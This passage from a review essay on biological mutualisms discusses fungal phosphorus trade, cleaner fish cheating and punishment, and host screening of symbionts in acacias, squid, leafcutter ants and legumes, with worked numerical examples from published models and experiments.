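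These measurements are not enough to support the market interpretation. If the rich side holds 90 units and the poor side 10, and fluid flow inside the hyphae swaps a tenth of each, nine units move to the poor side and one moves to the rich side. Mixing alone has then moved a net eight units from rich to poor. Whiteside and colleagues filmed particles travelling far faster than diffusion would carry them, which shows that the fungus transports its contents actively. But the flow often reversed within seconds, and active flow that keeps reversing can also mix the contents. The filmed networks contained no quantum dots, so the films cannot show whether the flow responds to inequality.

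The difference in exchange rates has a similar weakness. The team could not track carbon over 60 days, so they used the weight of the fungus on each side as a proxy for it. If equal weights of fungus grew on both sides and each side passed on a tenth of its phosphorus, growth per unit of phosphorus would be nine times higher on the poor side, even though both sides were trading with the same root. Whiteside and colleagues acknowledge that they need more precise data on carbon, including how the fungus moves it. The increase in total delivery is harder to explain by mixing, but its p-value was 0.04, so the result needs repeating.

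Van't Padje, Werner and Kiers (2020), in *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots*, used the same kind of dish to study sudden changes. They put phosphorus of a different colour in each of the three compartments. In the "crash" treatment they cut the hyphae leading to one compartment, and in the "boom" treatment they doubled the phosphorus in that compartment. They harvested dishes after one, two and three weeks.

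After the crash, the fungus made up for the loss by delivering more phosphorus from the pool nearest the root. After the boom, it stored the surplus until the root's demand rose. Van't Padje and colleagues conclude that the fungus controlled how much carbon the root would give for each unit of phosphorus.

A fungus could get more carbon by holding back some of its phosphorus. Suppose a root gives 10 units of carbon for 10 of phosphorus, but only 12 for 20, because it has little use for the second ten. A fungus that delivers all 20 at once gets 12 units of carbon. If it delivers 10 and keeps the rest until the root needs more, it might get 10 for each batch, or 20 in total. But fungi also store phosphorus for their own later growth, so the same delay could occur even if its effect on the exchange rate played no part in its evolution.

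Both quantum-dot experiments used a single fungal strain, so the root had no other supplier. A plant with several fungi could send its carbon to the others if one withheld phosphorus, much as *Medicago* sent less to the hoarding species. Repeating the boom with a second fungus on the same root would show whether storing phosphorus still benefited the fungus that stored it.

### Making the plant more dependent

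A fungus could also raise the value of its phosphorus by reducing how much the plant can absorb on its own. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) modelled whether natural selection would favour this.

In their model, a plant's fitness is CᵃP¹⁻ᵃ, where C and P are the carbon and phosphorus it has after trading and a is the relative importance of carbon. If a is one half, fitness is the square root of C × P, and the plant benefits from trading carbon for a little more phosphorus as long as it gives up less than about C/P units of carbon per unit of phosphorus. With invented numbers, a plant with 8 units of carbon and 4 of phosphorus would give up to about 2 units of carbon per unit of phosphorus. If a fungus halves the plant's phosphorus, the plant is worse off, but the limit rises to about 4, so its fungi can get twice as much carbon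 for each unit of phosphorus they provide.

Restricting the plant costs the fungus something, so it does not always pay. The model contains many plants and fungi, and each divides what it trades among its partners in proportion to what they send. A fungus's fitness falls by the fraction r that it invests in restriction. Wyatt and colleagues find that restriction evolves when plants would otherwise absorb an appreciable amount of phosphorus themselves and when

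e > n / b,

where e is the cost-effectiveness of restriction, n the number of fungi on each plant and b the importance of carbon to the fungus. If b is one half, e must exceed 2 for a fungus that has the plant to itself, and 10 if it shares the plant with four others.

The threshold rises because every fungus on the plant benefits when the plant needs more phosphorus, while only the fungus that restricts the plant bears the loss. The fungi face the same free-rider problem as symbionts that help a shared host, except that here free riding protects the host. None of the fungi would restrict the plant, even though all of them might do better if they all did.

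Partner choice gives the plant no protection against a fungus that harms it in some way other than supplying less phosphorus. A plant that compares its fungi by the phosphorus they send has no reason to avoid the one that is restricting it, since that fungus may offer terms as good as any other. Refusing its phosphorus would only leave the plant with a worse trade.

Restriction can keep the mutualism going because restricted plants have to keep trading. In soil with plenty of phosphorus, unrestricted plants send their fungi less carbon, so the fungi send less phosphorus, and the trade can shrink until it stops.

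Some plants even end up fitter, because they put more effort into fixing carbon, which they do relatively well, and trade more of it. Where trade would have continued anyway, this happens only if each fungus has few plants and each plant has many fungi. A plant that controls much of a fungus's carbon can get more phosphorus per unit of carbon by sending less, but when every plant does so, the fungi invest less in the trade and all the plants do worse. Restriction helps by making plants less likely to withhold carbon in this way.

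Where soil phosphorus is very high, trade cannot make up for what the plant loses to restriction, and the plant would do better without fungi. Plants have some ability to leave the partnership. Duan and colleagues describe how high phosphorus shuts down a set of plant proteins that otherwise help the fungi colonise roots.

It is less certain that fungi restrict plants in nature. Wyatt and colleagues cite evidence that these fungi suppress the plant's own uptake of phosphorus at the molecular level. But the plant itself may absorb less through its roots to save resources once a fungus supplies phosphorus, and uptake would fall after the fungus arrives in either case. Finding a fungal gene that suppresses uptake, and showing that removing it restores uptake, would be much better evidence.

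### Trade without assessment

Some exchanges do not look like a market. Van't Padje and colleagues acknowledge several well-documented exceptions, including one from a 2012 experiment in which Walder and colleagues linked flax and sorghum plants through a shared fungal network. The two species contain different proportions of carbon-13, which showed the team which plant had supplied the network's carbon. They used other isotopes to trace nitrogen and phosphorus from the network to each plant. Sorghum supplied most of the carbon and got little in return, while flax supplied little carbon and received up to 94% of the nutrients.

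This is the opposite of what we would expect if fungi reward the plants that give them the most carbon. A defender of market theory could reply that the relevant measure is how much extra carbon a plant gives for extra phosphorus. Sorghum may already have had all the phosphorus it could use, so that sending it more would have brought the fungus no extra carbon. The totals Walder and colleagues measured cannot confirm this. The sorghum also grew about as well as before, so giving away carbon may have done it very little harm.

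Plants without chlorophyll are a clearer exception. They take minerals and carbon from fungi and give nothing back. The fungi get that carbon from green plants nearby. Fungi can cheat too, and MykoWeb mentions a normally helpful *Glomus* species that causes a wilting disease in tobacco. Van't Padje and colleagues reply that market theory predicts neither perfect choice nor the disappearance of cheats. This is fair, but a theory that allows any number of exceptions is hard to test.

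Duan and colleagues describe an alternative called the surplus carbon hypothesis. Plants often make more sugar than they can use for growth, and the excess flows to whichever fungi use the most, much as in the simpler explanation Underwood and Poole considered for pea nodules. Hyphae near a sugar-rich root grow better and carry more phosphorus to it. Each side would then seem to reward the other, even though neither had assessed its partner.

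As in peas, the two views differ most over a partner that uses a lot of sugar and delivers little. Such a partner should do well only if carbon follows demand. The hoarding *G. aggregatum* received less carbon than its generous relative, which favours assessment. The poor fungus on *Allium* received far more carbon per unit of phosphorus than the good one, which suggests any assessment is imprecise. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same root.

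The 2025 model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* shows how far trade can get without assessment. A plant and a fungus each take up carbon and phosphorus, exchange some, and grow by whichever of the two they have less of. Let X be the size of the plant and Y the size of the fungus. In each of ten steps, they grow by

plant: the smaller of αX + εY and (1 − γ)X

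fungus: the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and βY + γX.

Here α is the plant's own ability to take up phosphorus, β the fungus's ability to take up carbon, γ the share of its carbon that the plant gives, and ε the share of its phosphorus that the fungus gives.

Suppose that α and β are both zero and that both partners start at size 1. Without trade, neither grows. If each gives half, both grow by half in every step and reach a size of about 58 after ten steps. If the fungus instead gives only 30%, it still grows to 1.5 in the first step, because carbon limits its growth and the extra phosphorus it keeps is no use to it. But the plant reaches only 1.3 and has less carbon to share, so after the second step the fungus is at 2.15 instead of 2.25, and it falls further behind from there.

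The simulations covered 231 combinations of α and β. A stable mutualism could evolve in 66% of them. In another 8%, the partners' exchanges drifted between mutualism and parasitism, and in about a quarter no stable exchange existed and one or both populations died out. Extinction followed when each partner evolved to take from the other the resource that the other lacked. Individuals that did more damage than their rivals gained a short-term advantage, until nothing was left to take. No stable exchange survived once either partner could meet at least 95% of its own needs.

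In the model, many populations that ended in stable mutualism went through a period of parasitism first. A one-sided exchange observed today could therefore be evolving into a balanced one, although parasitism in the model also led to extinction in some cases.

The model has one plant and one fungus, but its equations can be extended to two fungi that share the plant's carbon equally. If each starts at half size and one gives 30% of its phosphorus while the other gives 50%, both still grow at the same rate, and both do worse than if both had given 50%. The fungus that gives less gains no advantage over the other, so it is an ineffective partner rather than a cheater. This holds only while carbon limits the growth of both fungi. If phosphorus limited their growth instead, the fungus that gives less would outgrow the other.

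The model also leaves out storage. A fungus that can store spare phosphorus, as *G. aggregatum* and *Rhizophagus* both do, gives up a future supply whenever it passes phosphorus on, even if it could not have used that phosphorus at the time.

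## Cleaner fish and their clients

A cleaner fish, unlike a yucca moth, can learn from a partner's response and change its behaviour when they next meet, a few minutes later. The best-studied species is the cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, which lives on coral reefs from the Red Sea to the Great Barrier Reef. Each adult keeps to a territory of a few cubic metres, called a cleaning station. Other reef fish, its clients, come there and hold still while the wrasse picks parasites off their skin and gills.

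A cleaner can have more than 2,000 interactions and eat about 1,200 parasites a day, and it can reduce the number of parasites on its clients by a factor of four or five, according to Bshary and Noë (2003) in *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice*. But Grutter and Bshary (2004), in *Cleaner fish, Labroides dimidiatus, diet preferences for different types of mucus*, found that cleaners prefer parrotfish mucus to gnathiids, the small parasitic crustaceans that are their main food. Mucus protects the client's skin, so eating it harms the client. When experimenters gave cleaners an anaesthetised surgeonfish without parasites, most scraped at its surface instead of eating the prawns provided.

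Researchers call each bite of mucus cheating. Cleaners generally take some mucus, so "cheating" here describes an act rather than a type of individual. Clients often jolt when a cleaner bites them, which lets observers estimate how often cleaners cheat. Clients with fewer parasites jolt more, so the jolts are unlikely to come from parasite removal.

### Eating, leaving and chasing

About 15% of client species hunt fish the size of a cleaner, and cleaners hardly ever bite these clients. The other species gain nothing by harming a cleaner. Some of them, called choosy clients, range over several cleaning stations and can switch between them. The rest, called resident clients, have small territories with access to only one station.

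In *Choosy reef fish select cleaner fish that provide high-quality service*, Bshary and Schäffer (2002) followed individual long-nosed parrotfish, a choosy species, for up to two hours. After a visit without a bite, the parrotfish returned to the same station for their next inspection in 65% of cases, but after a bite they went to a different station in about 90% of cases.

If a client returns with a probability of 0.65 after each peaceful visit, the cleaner can expect 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, further visits in a row. If it bites once and then behaves, it can expect only 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.3. By these figures, biting benefits the cleaner only if the bite is worth more than the roughly 1.6 visits it loses. The true loss is probably smaller, because some clients come back after trying another station. Cleaners might also be more inclined to bite clients that are about to move on, which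 would produce the same association even if bites did not drive clients away.

Resident clients chased the cleaner after more than 60% of bites, and 95% of the chases ended the visit. The next visit usually followed within minutes. In visits after a chase, the median jolt rate across 36 client species was zero, compared with an average of about five jolts per 100 seconds.

### Training cleaners with plates

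*Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) tested whether these responses change a cleaner's behaviour by replacing the clients with plastic plates on levers. Each plate carried pieces of prawn and pieces of a prawn and fish-flake mixture. Eating prawn stood for biting mucus, and eating the mixture stood for removing parasites. Before training, all 24 cleaners preferred prawn, which made up 91% of the first seven items they ate.

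The cleaners were then split into three groups of eight for six training trials. One group could eat freely. When a cleaner in the second group ate prawn, the plate "fled" for a minute, and if the cleaner ate prawn again, the plate disappeared until the next trial. When a cleaner in the third group ate prawn, the plate chased it around the tank for a second or two. In the final test, the plate did not respond, so any restraint had to come from what the cleaners had learned. The second and third groups both ate significantly less prawn than before, while the group that had eaten freely went from 92% prawn to 100%.

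The experiment is good evidence that losing access to food teaches cleaners restraint. The chase's added effect is less clear, because the plate that chased cleaners also disappeared after the second piece of prawn. The field data have the same weakness, because chases on the reef nearly always end the visit too. Testing a plate that chased the cleaner but was never taken away would separate the two effects.

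Bshary and Noë describe punishment as a sequence in which one animal gains at another's expense, the victim responds in a way that at first harms both, and the offender then behaves in a way that benefits the victim. A resident client that chases a cleaner soon returns to the same cleaner and gets better service, whereas a yucca that punished moths would share the benefit with its neighbours. The cleaner has to know which client chased it, because otherwise one chase might make it slightly gentler with all its clients, and the chaser would get only a fraction of the benefit. Laboratory tests have shown that cleaners can recognise individual clients.

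Resident clients may punish cleaners in advance. Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast and watched how the local fish received them. Residents fled from the newcomers in 16% of interactions and chased them without apparent reason in 26%. The newcomers did not bite residents at first, and in about 80% of encounters they spent the whole time stroking the client with their fins, which prevents them from feeding. Choosy clients and newcomers treated each other normally from the start. Bshary and Noë suggest that residents expect heavy cheating and first demonstrate that they can punish it. Alternatively, territorial fish may just be wary of strangers. Either way, residents put effort into a relationship that choosy clients do not need.

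### Who is served first, and who is bitten

Choosy clients also wait less. When a choosy client and a resident invited inspection at the same time, the cleaner went to the choosy one in 65 of 66 cases. It did this even when the choosy client was smaller and so probably carried fewer parasites. This benefits the cleaner because a resident that has to wait will still be there later, while a choosy client may not return. The median probability that the parrotfish returned for their next inspection was 60% if the cleaner had inspected them and zero if it had ignored them in favour of another client.

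Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force in the payoff*, ruled out the possibility that choosy clients are a better meal for some reason other than size by offering cleaners two plates with equal amounts of food. The experimenters withdrew the "choosy" plate if the cleaner started on the other one, and left the "resident" plate until the cleaner had finished. By the second session of five trials, 10 of 12 cleaners usually went to the choosy plate first. The next day the plates swapped roles, and after one session of confusion, 11 of the 12 usually went to the new choosy plate first. The cleaners did not need to understand competition because, as Bshary and Grutter point out, simply avoiding the plate they had emptied last would have been enough.

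Clients with a choice of cleaners therefore get faster service, but not clearly gentler service. Choosy clients jolted less than residents on average, but larger residents jolted less than smaller ones, and choosy and resident species of similar size did not differ significantly. Chasing seems to restrain cleaners about as well as leaving does, although it takes effort from the resident.

The common element is leverage, the ability to harm the other party or withhold something it needs. Choosy clients can withhold their parasites, residents can chase the cleaner, and predators can kill it, which seems to work best. Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, modelled clients that cannot cheat in return and can only influence how long a visit lasts. In the model, both sides benefit when clients have enough control over the length of the visit. As that control weakens and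 cleaners gain more from biting, the relationship shifts towards parasitism.

Some choosy species visit cleaners both alone and in large schools. Individuals that came alone jolted about five times per 100 seconds, and those in schools about 20 times. A fish in a school could swim to another station, but it stays as long as the others do, so the cleaner risks little by biting it. These observations were unpublished when Bshary and Noë reported them, and a busy station might also affect the cleaner in other ways.

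Clients that are still deciding whether to approach also have leverage over cleaners. They almost always invited inspection after apparently seeing a peaceful interaction, but rarely after seeing a conflict (medians of 100% and 15%). In 15 of 16 client species, cleaners bit their current client less when a greater number of choosy clients were nearby. Resident bystanders had no significant effect, presumably because they would have to come back anyway.

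### Males that punish females

Cleaners often work in pairs, a large male with a smaller female. If one of them bites and the client leaves, the biter has had a mouthful but its partner loses the rest of the meal. In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010) tested how males respond by giving eight pairs a plate of prawn and flakes and removing it as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the removal.

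The plate came back 60 seconds later. Females that had been chased were now less likely to eat prawn and ate more flakes for each piece of prawn, and the males got more food than the first time. When a temporary partition prevented the male from chasing, neither the female's choices nor the male's intake changed significantly. The study was small and tested the two conditions separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

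The male is a third party because the client loses the mucus, not him. Biologists have often explained this kind of punishment in humans by its benefits to the group. The male cleaner's behaviour doesn't require that explanation, since he loses food when the client leaves and regains some of it when the female holds back. In *Reluctant hero?* (2010), Raihani says that males are "making sure that they get a decent meal". The client gets better service as a by-product. The case can't explain why humans sometimes punish offences that do them no harm, because a male cleaner that lost no food would have no comparable reason to chase the female.

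It is harder to predict which females a male should punish most. A familiar female will probably clean with him again, so he has more time to benefit from her restraint. But if his own reproduction depends on hers, harming her also harms him, and a stranger is the better target. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* reports that females behaved better beside males they did not know. That fits the idea that males punish strangers more, but females might also be cautious with an unfamiliar male whatever he does.

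### Need, hunger and other food

A client's leverage can change within a single visit. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a client with need k that gains k − t from further cleaning at time t, because fewer parasites remain. The client leaves once the cleaner's exploitation, x, exceeds that gain. A client with a need of 0.5 therefore tolerates an x of up to 0.5 at the start, but only up to 0.2 by time 0.3. The cleaner cannot see how many parasites a client has, and in most versions of the model its best strategy is to bite less and less as the visit goes on.

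Pessina and colleagues filmed cleaners on a reef in French Polynesia and timed visits with at least two jolts. The time between the first and second jolt was longer than the time before the first, by about 38% in *L. dimidiatus* and about 89% in a related species, *L. bicolor*. *L. bicolor* roams over large areas, so clients cannot easily find or avoid a particular individual, and their threat to go elsewhere next time should matter little. The threat of ending the current visit seems to be enough to produce the longer delay before the second jolt. *L. bicolor* is still less cooperative than *L. dimidiatus*, because it bites more often overall.

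In the laboratory, both species ate more flakes between the first and second pieces of prawn than before the first. The plate had the same 50% chance of being removed each time, so the fish had no reason to become more careful. They seem to have applied a habit from the reef.

Service also depends on how hungry the cleaner is. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) reports field records from Egypt in which residents jolted less when the cleaner had just fed on several visiting, choosy clients in a row. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, well-fed cleaners also caused fewer jolts than hungry ones. These results conflict with the simple market account, which predicts that a cleaner with plenty of clients can treat them badly.

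Four experiments with plates gave mixed results. Well-fed cleaners were more restrained in one, less restrained in another, and no different in a third. In the fourth, Triki and colleagues varied how unpleasant the flake mixture was. At 40% flakes, well-fed cleaners ate more of the forbidden prawn than hungry ones did, but at 10%, hunger made no significant difference. A full cleaner perhaps gains less from another bite of mucus, but it also loses less if the client leaves. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much better mucus tastes than parasites.

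Triki and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed half the cleaners from an area. Clients there had fewer cleaners to choose from, but they did not jolt more. The remaining cleaners did not work longer or more often, so clients were inspected less often and showed signs of anaemia, probably from blood-sucking parasites. The harm came from less cleaning rather than more biting, so a study that counted only jolts would have missed it.

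Some cleaners hardly need controlling. Caribbean cleaning gobies eat scales and mucus as well as parasites, but *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that they prefer the parasites, which their clients want removed. In *The cleaning goby mutualism*, Soares and colleagues looked for the punishment and partner switching seen in the wrasse's clients and found neither.

Cleaners can also have other sources of food. Dunkley, Ward and colleagues (*To clean or not to clean*, 2020) studied cleaner wrasse in an isolated tidal lagoon on the Great Barrier Reef, where the cleaning mutualism broke down. Adults elsewhere get all their food from clients, but in the lagoon both adults and juveniles also pecked at coral. A cleaner with another source of food loses less when a client swims away, so the threat of losing clients should do less to deter it from cheating. But the tides might have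 disrupted cleaning in other ways, and the cleaners may have pecked at coral only because they had too few clients.

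## Acacia ants and leafcutter ants: recruiting good partners

An acacia that houses ants in its hollow thorns takes a greater risk with a new partner than a reef fish does with an unfamiliar cleaner. The fish can swim away after one bad bite, but an ant colony can occupy the tree for a long time. Nothing about a newly arrived queen shows whether her future workers will drive off the animals that eat the tree's leaves.

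Economists call this a problem of hidden characteristics, in which one party cannot see the other's quality before they interact. The dispute over yuccas concerned hidden actions, which a partner takes after the relationship has begun. In *Let the Right One In*, Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011) treat only hidden characteristics as a problem of partner choice, and ask how a host that cannot tell candidates apart can still end up with good partners.

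### Signals and terms of entry

One solution is signalling, in which the party with the hidden quality acts first and the other party judges it by that action. A builder can signal careful work by guaranteeing a roof for ten years, because a careless builder who offered the same guarantee would lose money on repairs. Painting "quality workmanship" on a van costs every builder the same, so customers learn nothing from it. A signal is hard to fake only if poor partners would lose more by sending it than they would gain by being accepted, or if whatever produces the signal also produces the quality.

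In *Passwords and eviction notices*, the biologist Jeremy Yoder compares Nod factors, the molecules that start a legume nodule, to a password that both helpful and freeloading rhizobia have. A plant would therefore struggle to tell the two apart by this signal alone.

The other solution is screening, in which the party that cannot see quality acts first by setting terms. A car insurer cannot watch its customers drive, but it can offer a cheaper policy under which they pay the first £1,000 of any damage. Careful drivers choose it because they expect few accidents, while reckless drivers choose the more expensive policy with full cover. Similarly, a host can screen symbionts without learning which are good, by offering conditions under which good ones gain by moving in and poor ones do not. Over many generations, good symbionts evolve to enter and poor ones evolve to stay away.

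In Archetti and colleagues' simplest example, half of the potential symbionts are good and half are poor. A host has a payoff of 1 with a good symbiont, 0.4 with a poor one and 0.8 alone. A demanding host makes entry difficult, which reduces its own payoff by 0.05, a good symbiont's by 0.1 and a poor symbiont's by 0.8. The table is based on the assumption that a demanding host loses 0.05 even if no symbiont enters.

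| | Undemanding host | Demanding host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good symbiont, if it enters | 1 | 0.9 |
| Poor symbiont, if it enters | 1 | 0.2 |
| Either symbiont, if it stays out | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Host's average return | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Every symbiont enters an undemanding host, so that host averages a payoff of 0.7, less than it would get alone. Poor symbionts stay out of a demanding host because they do better elsewhere, so that host has a good partner half the time and no partner the other half, and averages 0.85.

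The demand benefits a host only if symbionts respond to it. If poor symbionts stayed away regardless, a host could drop the demand and get an average payoff of 0.9. So if both sides of the game choose at the same time, hosts do best to be undemanding, and every symbiont enters. A physical obstacle avoids this problem as long as some poor symbionts keep trying to get in, because a host without the obstacle would let them into its tissues. That host alone would bear the loss, whereas a yucca that punished its moths would share the benefit with its neighbours.

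Keeping poor symbionts out makes sense when they are worse for the host than having no symbiont. If they are merely less useful than good ones, the host may do better to offer two sets of terms, one hard and one easy. Suppose effort e benefits the host by 2e and sets a good symbiont back by e² and a poor one by 2e², and that symbionts gain nothing by living alone. By the equations in *Let the Right One In*, with equal numbers of each kind, the best hard terms require an effort of 1 for a reward of 1.11, and the best easy terms require an effort of 0.33 for a reward of 0.22. A poor symbiont would lose 0.89 on the hard terms and breaks even on the easy ones. A good symbiont gains 0.11 on either, so a tiny bonus is enough to make it take the hard terms. The host gives up that 0.11 because it cannot tell the two kinds apart; if it could, it would offer the good symbiont a reward of 1 for the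 same effort.

Hosts can also specialise, each offering a fixed reward and requiring a fixed level of service. In that case, Archetti and colleagues expect both good and bad symbionts on hosts with low rewards and requirements, but only good ones on hosts where both are higher.

### Bacteria that have to glow

Their main biological example is the bobtail squid, which houses the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* in a light organ. The light may hide the squid's shadow from predators below. Producing light takes about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that do not glow grow faster in the laboratory. Yet researchers have found only glowing strains in the light organs of wild squid.

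The squid's light organ contains enzymes that turn oxygen into compounds toxic to bacteria, such as hydrogen peroxide. Luciferase, the enzyme that makes the bacteria glow, uses up oxygen, leaving less to make these compounds. Mutants that cannot glow normally are three to four times worse at colonising the squid. A bacterium could hardly get this protection without glowing, because the same reaction provides both. In Sharp and Foster's model, host control remained stable only when there was a link of this kind.

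Inside an established colony, a dark bacterium is also safe once its neighbours have lowered the oxygen, much like the non-fixing strain in a mixed pea nodule. It is unclear whether dark bacteria evolved to avoid the squid or simply die when they enter. Archetti and colleagues suggest letting bacteria evolve alongside squid that cannot make the poison. If the poison keeps dark strains out, those strains should begin to colonise these squid.

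### Feeding a fight

A host can use poison to select good partners only if the same trait lets partners both resist the poison and help the host. A host might instead set off a competition among potential partners that good ones tend to win.

Leafcutter ants may do this. They feed leaves to a fungus that they grow for food, and many carry on their bodies bacteria whose antibiotics help control *Escovopsis*, a mould that attacks the fungus. Ants pass one genus of these bacteria, *Pseudonocardia*, to their young nestmates. But several studies have found other antibiotic producers on the ants, apparently picked up from the soil, where most bacteria would be useless to them.

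Scheuring and Yu (2012), in *How to assemble a beneficial microbiome in three easy steps*, model a host that cannot recognise antibiotic producers and gives all its bacteria the same food. Non-producers grow faster because they use no resources to make antibiotics. Producers resist their own antibiotics, which would otherwise kill them, and usually resist many other antibiotics too.

More food can favour antibiotic producers, even though they grow more slowly than non-producers, because they turn part of it into antibiotics. In one set of values from the model, non-producers have a maximum growth rate of 2.5. Producers have a rate of 2, which falls to 1.6 because they divert a fifth of their food to antibiotics. Without antibiotics, they would lose at any level of food supply. As an invented example, suppose producers must eat 4 units of food to make enough antibiotic to push their rivals'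 growth rate below 1.6. They then need 80% of the food to win if the host supplies 5 units, but only 20% if it supplies 20.

Even then, the producers need a head start. When food is plentiful and the antibiotics work, whichever side starts out common enough takes over and keeps the other out. More food greatly improves the producers' chances, while stronger antibiotics or a larger investment in them make less difference. Ants can give producers a head start by passing *Pseudonocardia* to their nestmates. A plant cannot do this for its roots, but it may grow in soil where producers are already common.

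The model also reconciles two rival explanations of where the ants' bacteria come from. Some biologists think *Pseudonocardia* has evolved alongside the ants for millions of years, and others think the ants keep recruiting new bacteria from the soil. In Scheuring and Yu's account, *Pseudonocardia* fills the ant's surface with antibiotics, so the only soil bacteria that can join it are resistant ones, most of which also produce antibiotics. The ants would then have several antibiotics at once, which would make it harder for the mould to evolve resistance.

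A strain that resisted antibiotics without spending resources on making them would also pass this filter. Scheuring and Yu give two reasons why it would not take over. Bacteria on a surface mostly live beside their own kind, so producers' antibiotics mainly protect other producers. The first small amount of antibiotic also helps far more than further doses, which usually lets producers and non-producers coexist. Screening therefore does not eliminate cheaters that are resistant themselves.

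### Acacias that pay well and badly

Heil, González-Teuber and colleagues compared four Central American acacia species in *Divergent investment strategies of Acacia myrmecophytes and the coexistence of mutualists* (2009). *Acacia cornigera* and *A. collinsii* give their ants plenty of nectar, solid food and nesting space, while *A. hindsii* and *A. chiapensis* give much less. According to Archetti and colleagues' summary of the results, defending ants occupied at least 95% of the trees in the high-reward species, while ants that do not defend the tree occupied 40 to 60% in the low-reward species. The high-reward trees also suffered less from herbivores. Heil and colleagues report that these trees gave more even when the same ant species lived on both kinds of tree, so the difference in rewards was not simply due to different ants.

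Archetti and colleagues expect this pattern when hosts offer different terms, but competition among the ants may produce it. When a defending queen and a non-defending queen settle in different parts of a generous acacia, the defended part grows faster. The defenders can then raise more workers and kill their rivals. On the less generous species, patrolling ants do not increase leaf area, so defending the tree gives a colony less of an advantage.

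The two kinds of ant also need different things from a tree. *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* reports that a single colony of a defending species takes over a whole tree. The colony needs many workers because the tree keeps growing new thorns that intruders can occupy. *Pseudomyrmex gracilis*, which does not defend the tree, uses it mainly for nesting space, and several of its small colonies may share one tree. Extra food should therefore be worth more to the defenders, as the model of hard and easy terms assumes for good partners.

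But this evidence does not distinguish screening from partner fidelity feedback. If a defended branch grows faster and feeds its ants better, that is the feedback described in the opening calculation, and it would favour defenders even if no other ants competed with them. The comparison also covers only four species, which may differ in other ways that matter to ants. *Increased Host Investment in Extrafloral Nectar (EFN) Improves the Efficiency* reports that more nectar improved the ants' defence against both herbivores and exploiters, which strengthens the case that food matters. But the exploiters in that study were nectar thieves, not queens competing to move in.

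A tree may also help the better ant compete by producing food that only that ant uses. In southern Peru, saplings of *Cecropia pungara* start producing food very early, sometimes before they have space for nests. Among the ants that settle there, only queens of *Pachycondyla luteola* gather food while founding a colony. About 90% of the trees house this species, whose inactivity suits a tree that often has to survive in shade. Archetti and colleagues suggest that the early food gives these queens a head start, though they cite no experiment that removed the food.

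A tree that encouraged its ants to fight would not necessarily get better defenders, because the best fighters are not always the best partners. In Kenya, four ant species compete intensely for whistling-thorn acacias, and almost every mature tree holds a single colony, according to *Polygyny does not explain the superior competitive ability of dominant ant associates*. Three of the species depend on these trees, while the fourth, *Crematogaster sjostedti*, nests under bark and in rotting wood. *Extreme specificity in obligate mutualism* names *C. sjostedti* as one of the two strongest competitors for occupied trees, yet it defends them poorly against herbivores. Its trees do fruit well, so it may not be a bad partner in every respect.

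### Testing the contest on leafcutter ants

Worsley, Innocent and colleagues (2021), in *Competition-based screening helps to secure the evolutionary stability of a defensive microbiome*, tested several steps of Scheuring and Yu's account on the leafcutter *Acromyrmex echinatior*. They first asked whether the ants feed all their bacteria or only the inherited ones. For ten days they gave workers sugar containing either ordinary carbon or the heavier carbon-13, then examined the bacteria where most of them live on the ant's body. Heavy carbon reached the RNA of the inherited *Pseudonocardia* and also of bacteria from the environment, such as *Streptomyces*. The food evidently did not go to *Pseudonocardia* alone, although some bacteria may have got the carbon second-hand from others.

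To recreate the conditions on an ant, the team grew *Pseudonocardia* for six weeks on agar, a jelly used for culturing bacteria. They then turned the agar over and put other bacteria on the clean side, which the *Pseudonocardia* secretions had reached. The strains that made no antibiotics grew faster than the antibiotic-producing *Streptomyces* on ordinary agar, but more slowly on the treated agar.

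Worsley and colleagues got the same result in direct contests, pairing each of two *Streptomyces* strains with each of ten non-producers. The *Streptomyces* were more likely to lose on ordinary agar and more likely to win on agar containing *Pseudonocardia* secretions. This is good evidence for one step of the model, because the same strains met under both conditions and only the secretions differed. One of the two *Pseudonocardia* species also slowed the other bacteria more, which agrees with an earlier finding that ant colonies carrying this species acquired fewer other bacteria.

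The experiments did not vary the amount of food, so they did not test the prediction that more food favours producers. They also tested only two competitors at a time in dishes, while an ant carries many species that arrive in different orders. Removing *Pseudonocardia* from young ants and tracking what grows in its place would be a more realistic test. Worsley and colleagues note that researchers can prevent *Pseudonocardia* from establishing, but that it is difficult to measure accurately which species win and lose on an ant.

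The non-producers that the team isolated from the ants themselves were highly resistant to antibiotics, like the cheaters that worried Scheuring and Yu, but they grew slowly even on ordinary agar. Worsley and colleagues regard them as temporary contaminants. This is plausible, although a strain that grows slowly on agar might do better on an ant.

It is also uncertain whether the recruited bacteria help the ants. *Streptomyces* from leafcutters can inhibit *Escovopsis* in a dish, but researchers have rarely found them on the young workers that tend the fungus. They may protect older workers from infections picked up while foraging, or they may just live in a place that *Pseudonocardia* has made suitable for them. In the second case, the filter would be real but would not have evolved to recruit them. The ants inherit *Pseudonocardia*, so it does not have to pass this filter.

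### Recruiting first, sanctioning later

A host that recruits well still needs some check on its partners' behaviour once they are inside. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* tested whether a wild legume, *Acmispon wrangelianus*, both recruits selectively and sanctions poor partners. The experiment used eight natural strains of rhizobia from the genus *Mesorhizobium*, ranging from useless to highly beneficial. Plants received one strain or one of the 28 possible pairs, with the strains labelled red and green.

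More helpful strains formed more nodules, both alone and in competition. Peas showed no such preference when bacteria entered their roots, but the strains tested on them all gave the same signals. Natural strains differ in many genes, so helpful ones may also give better signals or be better at invading roots.

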